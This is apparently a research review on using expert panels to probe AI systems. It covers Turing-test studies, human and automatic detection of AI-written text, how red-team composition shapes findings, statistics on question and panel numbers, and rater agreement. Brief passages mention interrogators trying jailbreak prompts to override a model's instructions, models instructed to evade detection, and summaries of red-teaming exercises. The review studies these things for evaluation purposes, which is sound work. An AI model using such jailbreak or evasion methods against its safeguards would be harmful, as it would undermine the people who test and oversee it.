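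The journal version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a 15-minute test with 205 other online workers. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, and again neither knowledge nor chatbot use predicted accuracy. Rathi and colleagues got the same null result from 50 people who read transcripts of earlier conversations instead of asking questions.

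These results compare ordinary students and online workers by their own estimates of what they know, so they do not show how specialists would perform. Jones and Bergen list a test with experts in AI or psychology as future work. Most interrogators also asked questions that revealed little, and in 61 percent of the five-minute games they made small talk. The most accurate ones typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to override a model's instructions. One of these methods was close to what Weintraub had suggested in 1991. However, few people tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

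The conversations contained usable evidence. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute tests. The original interrogators had been right about 55 percent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right about 89 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 78 percent. People may be unable to see some of these patterns, and the newer models may have seen similar text in training, so these figures do not show how well a skilled human could do.

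The best evidence that experience helps comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid nine freelancers to judge whether English nonfiction articles were written by a person or an AI system. The first batch had 60 articles, half of them from GPT-4o. The four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The five who often used them for writing and editing flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and only about 3 percent of the human ones.

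These five experienced readers then judged four more batches. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, although they had received no training or feedback. The inexperienced readers had been almost as confident, but they used poor clues, such as treating any unusual word as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused.

The sample is small and not random. After one of the first five participants did almost perfectly, the researchers looked for four more people with a similar background. All four also did well, so the first was probably not just a gifted reader, but nine people are too few to estimate how common this skill is among frequent users.

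### Task, time and incentives

The two research groups measured different kinds of experience. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user in Jones and Bergen's survey, but not as one of Russell and colleagues' experts. Those experts had developed their skill over many hours of reading and correcting AI-written prose, the same kind of work the test required.

The material also differed. An article of several hundred words contains many choices of vocabulary, structure and quotation, while the median game in the five-minute tests had eight messages of at most 300 characters each. The most successful models in those tests had instructions to write like a particular kind of young person. Such instructions matter in a short chat. In the transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, interrogators were right 69 percent of the time when the language model had no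 assigned persona and 40 percent when it had one. Disguise worked less well in the longer articles. Even when OpenAI's o1-pro had a list of the experts' clues and instructions to avoid them, the experts' majority vote was right on all 60 articles in the batch.

More time helps only if judges use it well. Tripling the length of the chats did not enable Jones and Bergen's interrogators to identify the persona-playing models. Russell's readers earned $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so they spent roughly four to eight minutes on each article, about as long as one of the short chats. But they spent that time examining text, and had to mark passages and write a paragraph defending each verdict.

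Incentives probably matter too. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared a two-minute chat with a single partner and a five-minute test in which the judge questioned a person and an AI system side by side. The longer test also had a quiz on the instructions and a bonus that doubled the pay for a correct verdict. Judges' accuracy against a model instructed to seem human rose from 44 percent in the short chat to 71 percent in the longer test. Because all the conditions changed together, the effect of the bonus alone is unknown. Each version had at most 41 judges, and the model was very small.

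*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) examined the knowledge that judges applied in a study in Finland. Thirty-six people questioned GPT-5.2 and another person in Finnish, and explained each of their 178 verdicts. Overall they did no better than chance, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, but accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. When judges relied on language, wrong verdicts exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. When they relied on what they knew or assumed about the limits of language models, right verdicts exceeded wrong ones by 29 points.

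That second figure is based on only 24 verdicts and falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39 percent of the explanations. Still, the pattern would help explain the null results in the surveys, because knowing about AI may not help judges much if they ask about topics like the weather.

### Identifying a machine and finding its flaws

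None of these experiments directly tests an expert panel, because a panel already knows that it is questioning a machine and wants to find out what the machine gets wrong. The clues that identify a machine are often unrelated to its errors. In Jones and Bergen's tests, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a participant to be human because the participant didn't know something an AI system would know. A system could also be identified by how well it performs. For example, a mathematician might recognize GPT-6 Astra from the quality of its proof without finding a flaw in it.

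Russell's readers had a similarly narrow skill. They could recognize an AI-written article by its repeated lists of three or a stock phrase in its last paragraph, but either could appear in a factually correct article. The researchers did not study factual accuracy because their readers seldom relied on it. A panelist with the same skill might even be a worse evaluator if they marked down a sound answer for familiar phrasing.

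Here too, useful knowledge is probably specific and affects what the evaluator does. An evaluator who suspects that a model answers correctly at first but gives way to a detailed argument for a wrong answer knows what to ask and how to tell whether the suspicion is right, whereas "language models make things up" is too general to suggest a question. The evaluator then needs subject knowledge to come up with a wrong argument plausible enough to try.

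A direct test would randomly split domain experts into two groups, brief one group on the system's likely weaknesses, and give both the same time with the system. Other experts, unaware of who had been briefed, would then check every reported error. Comparing the groups' confirmed errors per hour would show whether the briefing helped, and comparing their false reports would show whether it made panelists too suspicious.

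### How knowledge goes stale

In 1991, 25 years after ELIZA appeared, a judge who knew how it worked could still use that knowledge against most of the programs in the Loebner contest. Knowledge of current systems can become outdated during a single study. Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments when OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model, so they added two batches of articles written by o1-pro. One of their five experts had caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each earlier batch, but caught only 17 percent of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones.

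The reader went wrong by taking contractions and slang as signs of a human, a rule that no longer worked because o1-pro used both. Colloquial Finnish misled the judges in Finland in much the same way. The other four experts still caught between 87 and 100 percent of the o1-pro articles. They relied on different clues, so the majority vote stayed accurate despite one reader's errors.

An evaluator's knowledge can also be too specific to one company's models. Another of Russell's experts, who had never used Anthropic's Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human-written ones in the same batch. Three others who had never used Claude, however, caught nearly all of its articles. People who know only new systems can also misjudge an old one. In the five-minute tests, interrogators took ELIZA for a human 23 percent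 of the time, in some cases because they did not expect an AI system to be rude or sarcastic.

Outdated knowledge wastes a panel's time and can give it false confidence in the system. A panelist who learned about language models from GPT-4 might spend half a session on school algebra, find no mistakes, and conclude that the system is reliable. Another might ask "are you sure?" after every answer, although GPT-5.2 hardly ever changed its answer in response to such objections. Neither panelist would have tried a coherent argument for a wrong answer, which may still sway the system when a bare objection does not.

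### Briefing and practice before a session

The evidence on training is not encouraging, although it again comes from studies of telling AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised people's accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to about 55 percent. Practice without feedback does not seem to help either. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, participants each judged 50 transcripts without learning which verdicts were right, and they did not improve. Russell and colleagues expect feedback to help their experts, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing practice with feedback, but neither group has tried it.

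A written list of clues is probably a poor substitute for practice. Russell and colleagues compiled their experts' clues into a guidebook and had GPT-4o use it to identify AI-written articles. The guidebook raised GPT-4o's average detection rate from 71 to 76 percent when it answered directly, but the model also flagged more human articles by mistake. It caught only 3 percent of the articles that o1-pro had written using the same guidebook to avoid detection. People may learn more from such a list than GPT-4o did, but a list covers only weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

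A briefing should therefore record when each weakness was last seen, in which model version and with what reasoning setting. Before the session, the organizers can test for each weakness in the system the panel will question. Ten new conversations per weakness are enough to show that a common failure is still present, but they can't show that a rare one is gone. If a system fails one time in ten, the chance of seeing no failures in ten independent attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A weakness that doesn't reappear should stay on the list at a lower priority. The briefing should also cover what the system now does well, so that panelists don't spend the session confirming it.

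Panelists could practice on stored answers from the same system, some sound and some with errors that specialists have confirmed. A panelist who flags nine of ten faulty answers but also six of ten sound ones misses few errors, but two in five of the errors they report are false alarms. Feedback after each answer would reveal this habit of over-flagging before it affects a verdict. Panelists then need some live practice in following up a suspicion, on questions that will not appear in the session.

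The panel should repeat the practice whenever the developer releases a new version and before questioning another company's model. Panelists should also reserve part of the session for problems not in the briefing, because a new model may fail in ways no one has written down yet.

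## Choosing the panel and its size

Few people know both a subject and how current AI systems tend to behave, so organizers usually need several people to cover both. Figures on what each kind of expert adds come from usability inspection, in which evaluators examine software and list problems its users are likely to have. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that usability specialists did better than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of software under test, did better still. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) gives numbers for a telephone banking system with 16 known problems. On average, one non-specialist found 22 percent of them, one usability specialist 41 percent and one double expert 60 percent.

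Adding more non-specialists might not have closed the gap, because the curve that Nielsen and Landauer fitted to the non-specialists' results levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for the other two groups level off at 16. But the comparison had no group that knew telephone systems but not usability, so it does not show what subject experts would miss on their own.

### Domain experts, AI experts and a moderator

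Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the field. In Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, physicists graded AI answers about high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. When asked how electrons pair up in these materials, one system offered neutron scattering as evidence. Neutron scattering can't reveal this, and none of the papers the system cited mentioned it. For some of the materials, the same answer repeated an early view that later experiments had overturned, although the later papers were in the system's library. An AI expert without a physics background would probably have missed these errors, because the answer was well organized and had more than 20 references.

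AI experts are more useful for working out why a system fails. The physicists noticed that the systems left out important experiments on quantum critical points, which are abrupt changes in a material's state at absolute zero. The missing papers never used the phrase "quantum critical point". An AI expert would suspect that the system was matching words, and could ask about one of the missing experiments by name. If the system then correctly explained how the experiment was relevant to the question, the weakness would be in its search for papers, not its understanding of the physics. Another example is that one system chose which graphs to show mainly from their captions. A physicist who didn't know this might conclude that it had misread a graph, when it had hardly examined the graph.

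A neutral moderator keeps time, makes sure that everyone uses the agreed wording in the fixed part of the session, and has panelists write down their findings before they compare notes, but doesn't judge the answers. Without a moderator, for example, a physicist and an AI expert may pursue one interesting error for half an hour without noticing that a whole topic is going untested. A moderator who works for the developer, or who belongs to one side of a dispute in the field, might cut off a line of questioning that should continue.

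*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that a moderator might ease. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts who helped evaluate it tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. The team ended up combining the experts' views with the developers' own judgment and scores from a language model. The researchers did not compare teams with and without a moderator, so the case for having one rests more on common sense than on evidence.

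### Differences of opinion within a field

Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductivity in 1986 and still disagree about its cause. Guo and colleagues therefore worked with 12 experts with different views of what matters most in the field. The experts wrote 67 questions. Some have an accepted answer, such as the chemical composition at which a particular transition occurs in one compound. Others are open, such as what evidence supports the idea of a quantum critical point. For that question the panel listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should include, and even the best AI answers covered only a few.

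The panel tested six systems. GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built answered from a library of 1,726 experimental papers, most of them from the reference lists of 15 review articles the experts recommended.

Nine experts graded the text of the answers, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the images that two of the systems supplied. The graders did not know which system had produced each answer. They gave 0 for a bad answer, 1 for an acceptable one and 2 for a good one on each of four criteria: balance between competing views, factual completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. Images had a separate grade for relevance. The researchers kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so that a strict grader could not lower the scores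 of just one system.

NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. All six systems satisfactorily answered a question that called for a definite number, but the experts found that the systems generally confused speculation with accepted results and wrote about both in the same authoritative tone. Guo and colleagues concluded that the systems were unsuitable for serious scholarly work without expert oversight.

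The researchers credit the curated library for NotebookLM's lead, but the comparison does not isolate the library's effect. They had also told NotebookLM to summarize the main competing views, and the panel graded answers partly on balance between views. The researchers' own system used the same papers, yet its grades for completeness did not differ significantly from those of any of the four web-based systems. The paper puts NotebookLM slightly ahead on brevity, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, a summary by two of the researchers (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), calls it the least succinct.

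The mixed panel matters most for the balance grade, because experts who all favored one explanation of superconductivity could have given full marks to an answer that left out the others. But the study reports only average grades, so readers can't see whether experts who favored different explanations graded the same answer differently.

Guo and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "highly laborious and expensive" but do not say how many hours it took. Putting 67 questions to six systems produces 402 answers. If an expert needs ten minutes to read an answer, look at its references and grade it, one pass through all the answers would take about 67 hours, and a second opinion on each would double that. Few people in the world can do this work, and the researchers write that the method does not scale to other fields or even to newer models.

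The systems answered in December 2024, the experts graded the answers in early 2025, and the paper came out in November 2025. By then some panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better, and all six systems have now been superseded. The experts graded stored first replies, so the study does not measure live questioning. Several experts reported that the answers improved when they asked follow-up questions, but nobody graded those exchanges.

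In June 2026, a different team (Cheng, He and colleagues, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*) used GPT-5 mini instead of repeating the expert grading. The model rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly highly cited papers on superconductivity supported each of nine proposed explanations. It found some support for at least one explanation in 5,446 papers. When the researchers varied the prompt and the model on a sample of 50 papers, the order of the explanations stayed much the same, and the largest differences were between models. This is evidence that the ratings are stable, but a model can be consistently wrong about what a paper supports.

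Organizers could use such a map to look for gaps in a panel. Three explanations dominate the literature: magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the crystal, and the strong interactions of electrons with one another. A panel on superconductivity should have a good reason to leave out any of these camps. But it should not simply copy the proportions in the literature, because those partly reflect which materials physicists have studied most, and a minority view may turn out to be right. Cheng and colleagues add that complete consensus is hard to reach "even among our own authors". If panelists reject an answer only because it takes the other side in an unresolved dispute, they should say so in their report. Otherwise, readers may think the system made a mistake.

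### Who selects and pays the panel

Google researchers helped run the superconductivity study, and a Google product performed best. Blind grading made it harder for the experts to favor that product, but it could not prevent bias in earlier choices, such as which systems to include and what instructions to give them. There is no sign that anyone biased these choices on purpose. Still, a reasonable decision by the organizers, such as giving NotebookLM special instructions, can affect the result.

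Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that the choice of team biases what red teaming finds. They compared public accounts of six exercises on models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some organizers handpicked experts, some recruited crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, and some used language models to attack other models.

The crowd teams had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to concentrate on kinds of harmful output that were easy to produce, which could leave more difficult ones completely untested. The expert teams had fewer limits on time, and in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. They chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Automated teams could miss other kinds of harmful output because the software that judged the replies was trained on existing collections of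 offensive text and covered only certain kinds of offense.

The six cases can't show how much of this was due to the people on the teams, because the experts also had more time than the crowds and sometimes better access to the model. Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the organizers gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and ample resources, which would help separate the effects. They also had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. Still, it is plausible that on any panel, people with little time look where they expect quick results, and that their training affects where they look.

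Independence from the developer also affects what happens to the findings. All of the six exercises uncovered problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflict of interest, while an outside team may recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. They suggest combining insiders and outsiders and requiring disclosure of the team's recommendations. In *Organization Matters*, an interview study of people in China who test AI systems or manage that work, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note that companies have strong reasons not to publish red-team results, since bad ones can damage their reputation. Panelists should therefore settle their right to publish before the session, when neither side knows how the system will do.

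Payment can distort a session. Panelists paid for each flaw they find have a reason to look for easy ones, and those who hope for more work from the developer have a reason to question its system gently. A fixed fee for time, from a funder with no stake in the result, weakens both incentives. If the developer has to pay, it can give the money to a third party that chooses the panel.

Choosing panelists deserves the same care, because a developer can unintentionally get a lenient panel, for instance by inviting experts who already use and like its product. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor gives each side a seat on the committee that chooses the judges. Organizers could adapt this by letting the developer and a known critic each nominate panelists and having someone else make the final choice.

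The developer's engineers can still help. They know the system best, and can explain its settings or provide a version without safety filters before the questioning starts, then leave the judging to others. Feffer and colleagues also offer a list of questions for organizers, including why each member is on the team, how many come from inside the company, what incentives they have and what the team is likely to overlook. Answering these in the panel's report would take a page at most. The report should also give the panel's full cost, which is not public for any of the six exercises. Without this figure, an outside group can't tell whether it could afford its own panel.

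### How many questions a panel needs

Even a well-chosen panel will miss a flaw if none of its questions brings the flaw out. Suppose the flaw affects a share p of the relevant answers. The chance that a single answer is free of it is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that n answers are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the flaw at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

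If a flaw appears in 5 percent of relevant answers, 20 questions have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of revealing it at least once. If it appears in 1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent. The table shows how slowly questioning reveals rare flaws.

| Share of relevant answers with the flaw | Chance of meeting it in 20 questions | In 60 questions | In 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 99.8 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
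| 5 percent | 64 percent | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 45 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent | 26 percent |

The same formula gives the value of a clean result. Suppose a panel asks 60 questions and sees no failure. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 and p is about 4.9 percent. There is a shortcut for any number of questions. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

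p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, 60 trials without a failure put an upper limit of 3/60, or 5 percent, on the failure rate. A panel that wants to lower the limit to 1 percent needs about 300 such trials. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. The limit means only that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 of 100 such sets of questions.

Both calculations assume that the panel recognizes every faulty answer. A panel without the right domain expert will miss some, so it learns less from each question. If the panelists notice only 60 percent of the faulty answers, a flaw that affects 5 percent of answers is as hard to detect as one that affects 3 percent. The chance of catching it in 20 questions falls from 64 to 46 percent, which a fully competent panel would reach with 12 questions. After 60 apparently clean answers, the failure rate could still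 be as high as 8 percent.

The assumption of independence is harder to meet. Suppose a system always fails on 5 percent of topics and never on the others. A panel that asks one question on each of 20 randomly chosen topics has a 64 percent chance of finding a bad topic. If it asks five questions on each of four topics instead, the chance drops to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. Having every panelist repeat a fixed core of questions has a similar effect. Ten panelists who each ask the same six questions get 60 answers and learn how consistently the system handles those questions, but they have tested it on only six.

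Follow-up questions break the assumption because each depends on the last reply. Informed evaluators also target suspected weaknesses, which makes p higher for their questions than for ordinary use. This helps the panel find flaws, but the resulting failure rate applies only to questions of that kind. Organizers who want an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use need a separate set of questions drawn at random from that use, each asked in a new conversation.

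### How many panelists

Nielsen and Landauer's model has the same form, with evaluators in place of questions. If a piece of software has N problems, and λ is the chance that one evaluator finds the average problem, then i evaluators working separately will find

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Across the 11 studies that Nielsen and Landauer analyzed, a single evaluator found an average of 31 percent of the problems (λ = 0.31). At that rate, five evaluators find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, and a sixth adds only about 5 percentage points.

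λ varies widely around these averages. In a test of a large office suite it was 0.12, so five people would find only 47 percent of the problems. For the double experts on the banking system it was 0.58, so five would find 99 percent. A panel questioning an AI system may find a smaller share than a usability team with similar skills. Every usability evaluator sees the same confusing menu, but an AI system can answer the same question well for one panelist and badly for the next.

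Organizers can estimate λ from their own panel. If there are N flaws in total, one panelist finds Nλ of them on average, and two together find Nλ(2 − λ). Dividing the second figure by the first gives 2 − λ. If one panelist finds 6 flaws on average and two together find 10 different flaws, then 2 − λ is 10/6 and λ is about 0.33. The estimated total is 6/0.33, or 18 flaws, of which five panelists would find between 15 and 16. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, such estimates of the total had a standard deviation of 21 percent with four evaluators and 11 percent with five, so they are too rough to use with a very small panel.

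The estimate also covers only flaws that people like the panelists can find. The non-specialists' results on the banking system gave an estimate of 12 problems, but there were at least 16. A panel of only physicians could likewise produce a reassuring curve that levels off early, because none of them tried the methods an AI expert would have used.

A simpler warning sign is a large number of flaws that were each reported by only one person. In the test of the office suite, 15 users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. Nielsen and Landauer took this as a sign that more problems remained, and they used their model to estimate a total of 166.

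Researchers call the difference between evaluators' lists the evaluator effect. Some of it follows from the model. If all problems are equally easy to find, two evaluators' lists share a fraction λ² of them and together cover 2λ − λ². The overlap is λ/(2 − λ) of the combined list, or 18 percent when λ is 0.31. Two competent evaluators can produce lists with little in common just because each has missed most of the problems.

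Experiments with recorded sessions confirm that the effect is large. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyze the same four videotapes of people using a program. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. All four found 20 percent of these, but 46 percent were on only one evaluator's list.

Even experienced evaluators notice different problems. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings to 19 experienced professionals. Nine of them watched sessions in which a moderator accompanied the user. On average, each reported 33 percent of all the problems the nine found, and 50 percent of those that at least one of them considered serious or critical. The other ten watched sessions without a moderator and did about the same, at 32 and 40 percent. The moderators worked with the users,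 not the evaluators, so the result is only indirect evidence about panels, but it gives little reason to expect that a well-run session will make everyone notice the same things.

The professionals also disagreed about how serious the problems were. For at least a quarter of the problems that several people reported, one person rated the problem critical and another rated it minor. Adding evaluators helps find missed problems, but it can't settle these disagreements.

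The flaws reported by panelists who question an AI system live will probably overlap even less, so one panelist's list is a poor basis for a verdict. A flaw shouldn't be doubted just because one person reported it, since the others may never have asked the question that revealed it.

Four or five panelists who work separately are a reasonable start, if they include both domain experts and AI experts. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that four evaluators would give the best return on cost for a medium-sized software project, although up to 16 were still worth paying for. If the panelists' first lists barely overlap, organizers should add people, preferably with different backgrounds.

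### Months of searching without a flaw

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much longer expert search for flaws as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do everything the human brain can do. In an interview at Google's developer conference on May 20, 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2025; transcript published by The Singju Post), he said that anyone can find an obvious flaw in current systems within minutes, for example in high-school mathematics. He said that finding one in a true AGI should take a team of experts "a couple of months".

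Hassabis gave a fuller version that July in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He suggested testing the system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, and perhaps also giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. Fridman objected that the experts would soon take the system's successes for granted and focus on whatever it did badly, although people have obvious weaknesses too. Hassabis replied that he would also look for great achievements, such as a new hypothesis in physics.

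The criterion measures the time to the first flaw. Because it has no fixed list of questions, it is less prone to contamination and saturation than a benchmark. His example from high-school mathematics would now be a poor place to start, but the criterion does not depend on it.

Months are a misleading unit, however, because the result depends on how many questions the experts ask. Suppose ten experts each ask ten questions an hour, six hours a day, for 40 working days, for a total of 24,000 questions. If none exposes a flaw, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 8,000 for the failure rate. With 300 experts, the total is 720,000 questions and the limit is about 1 in 240,000. On these assumptions, Hassabis's second version is 30 times as strict as his first, although the two sound alike. Anyone who runs such a test should report the number of questions or expert-hours as well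 as the number of months.

The time it takes to find a single flaw also varies a lot by chance. If 1 percent of answers have an obvious flaw, the first one turns up after 100 questions on average. But about one search in 20 will end within the first five questions, and another one in 20 will take about 300 or more. Comparing two systems by their first flaws would often put them in the wrong order. Recording when each of the first 20 or 30 distinct flaws appeared would give a steadier comparison from the same work.

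The organizers also need to define what counts as obvious before the search begins, because a few hundred specialists would include some who find obvious what nobody else would notice. Giving the same questions to human experts would help answer Fridman's objection by showing which failures are also common among humans. The developer would have to leave the system unchanged throughout, or the later weeks would test a different version.

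If the experts found no flaws in such a search, that would be strong evidence that obvious flaws are rare in the areas they covered. An early failure is harder to interpret, because the expert may have found the first of many weaknesses or the only one.

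## Scoring a session and measuring agreement

At the end of a session, the organizers have transcripts and a separate list of suspected flaws from each panelist. The panel still has to decide how serious each flaw is and what to do when its members disagree. Readers also need to know how much the verdict depends on who graded the answers and which questions the panel asked.

### From transcript to scores

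For each finding, a panelist should record the question, the system's exact words, what is wrong with them and the evidence for saying so, so that someone else can check it. It also helps to note whether a flaw is present before rating how serious it is. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used this order to grade AI replies to people in distress. Raters marked whether a reply did something, such as endorsing the user's view of who was to blame, and rated its strength from 1 to 4 only if it did. On a single scale from 0 to 4, an average of 1 could mean that every rater saw a mild case or that three in four missed a severe one.

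The moderator then merges the lists and removes duplicates. Each panelist separately rates the severity of every flaw on the merged list, including flaws they didn't notice themselves. The severity levels need written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two AI graders sorted test items about clinical notes by importance. Of the 52 items that one grader called "supporting", the other called 37 "critical".

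A rubric, which lists the criteria and describes each score level, gives graders a common standard. In the same study, an outside clinician who applied the written rubric to 12 findings matched the existing grade on nine and was one level off on the other three. But the rubric raised the share of items that one family of models rated critical from 51 to 64 percent. A rubric's wording therefore affects how many critical flaws a panel reports, so organizers should finalize it before the session.

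Raters agree most on criteria they can check in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts annotate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the typical pair of experts reached .77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only .29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences.

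*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a similar result from live consultations. A second patient actor repeated ten scenarios with physicians and two AI systems. Total scores on case-specific rubrics with defined levels from 0 to 2 put the three in nearly the same order both times (rank correlation of .915). Several broader ratings were less repeatable.

A panel can apply this by breaking up vague criteria. For example, the superconductivity panel could replace its mark for supporting evidence by asking separately whether each cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim. The report still needs a place for findings that fit none of the items.

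Panelists should finish scoring before they discuss anything. Discussion can correct a slip, such as a misread reply, but scores given or revised afterwards no longer show what each person would have concluded alone. The organizers should keep both the original scores and any revised ones.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose four panelists rate a reply about the dose of a medicine on a scale of 1 to 5. Three find it clear and accurate and give it 5. The fourth, a pharmacist, gives it 1 because the dose would be dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. The average is 4, which suggests a good answer with a minor fault. A majority vote would also pass the reply, three to one. Readers learn about the danger only if the panel reports every serious finding.

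An average can also represent a judgment that nobody made. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. One criterion was how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 percent of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4. The stricter one gave 163 of those a 2, and the resulting average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

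The psychiatrists had practiced together for 90 minutes before they started. Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement could not have resolved the dispute. Splitting the criterion in two would probably have helped the psychiatrists agree on what each reply contained, but not on whether that was enough. In such a case, the panel can state both standards and give the result under each.

Majority voting discards many real flaws that are hard to see. If each of five experts has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, at least three will notice it only 16 percent of the time, but at least one will do so 83 percent of the time. Usability evaluators' lists of problems often overlap little, even for severe ones. In the eleven studies that *The evaluator effect* reviews, the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent.

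A majority of non-specialists can miss a flaw even when it is on their rubric. Chi and colleagues had about three members of the public grade each reply, and the majority caught 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

Reporting every finding has the opposite weakness. If each of five experts wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound replies, independently of the others, 23 percent of those replies will draw at least one objection, but almost none will draw objections from a majority. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows this trade-off with AI judges. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether AI systems' replies took the missing information into account. Four language models and three physicians then judged 50 of the replies. When approval from two of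 the four models was enough, the models passed 16 replies that the strictest physician rejected. Requiring approval from all four, so that a single objection failed a reply, cut this number to 8. It also raised the number of replies that the physician approved but the models failed from 1 to 3. With only 50 replies, the difference between the rules is uncertain.

Averages and votes suit criteria that every panelist can judge, such as clarity. For a serious finding, another expert in the same specialty should check the evidence without knowing who reported it. The panel should drop the finding only if the evidence doesn't support it.

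### Cohen's kappa

Two raters agree on some answers by luck. If each approves 90 percent of answers at random, they will give the same verdict on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. For scores on a scale, a weighted version of kappa, which Kumar and colleagues used, penalizes a three-point difference more than a one-point difference.

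Afrasyab's three physicians were Afrasyab himself and two independent clinicians, whose ratings provide a worked example. One clinician approved 52 percent of the 50 replies, the other approved 70 percent, and they agreed on 74 percent. By chance they would both approve 0.52 × 0.70 of the replies and both reject 0.48 × 0.30, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.508. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or 0.47.

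Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was .64 for all three, but agreement varied widely between pairs. Afrasyab's kappa was .88 with the stricter clinician and .59 with the more lenient one. A majority verdict would mostly match the ratings of Afrasyab, who designed the study, so he treats the two independent clinicians as the main reference.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, and the more lenient one approved 11 of those 13. As a result, the stricter clinician put the systems' failure rate at 48 percent and the more lenient one put it at 30 percent. The kappa of .64 doesn't reveal this difference, so a panel should also publish each rater's approval rate.

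Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened prompts behind these replies and judged that 14 were still answerable. For those, raters could reasonably differ on whether a reply needed to express any doubt.

### The intraclass correlation and extra raters

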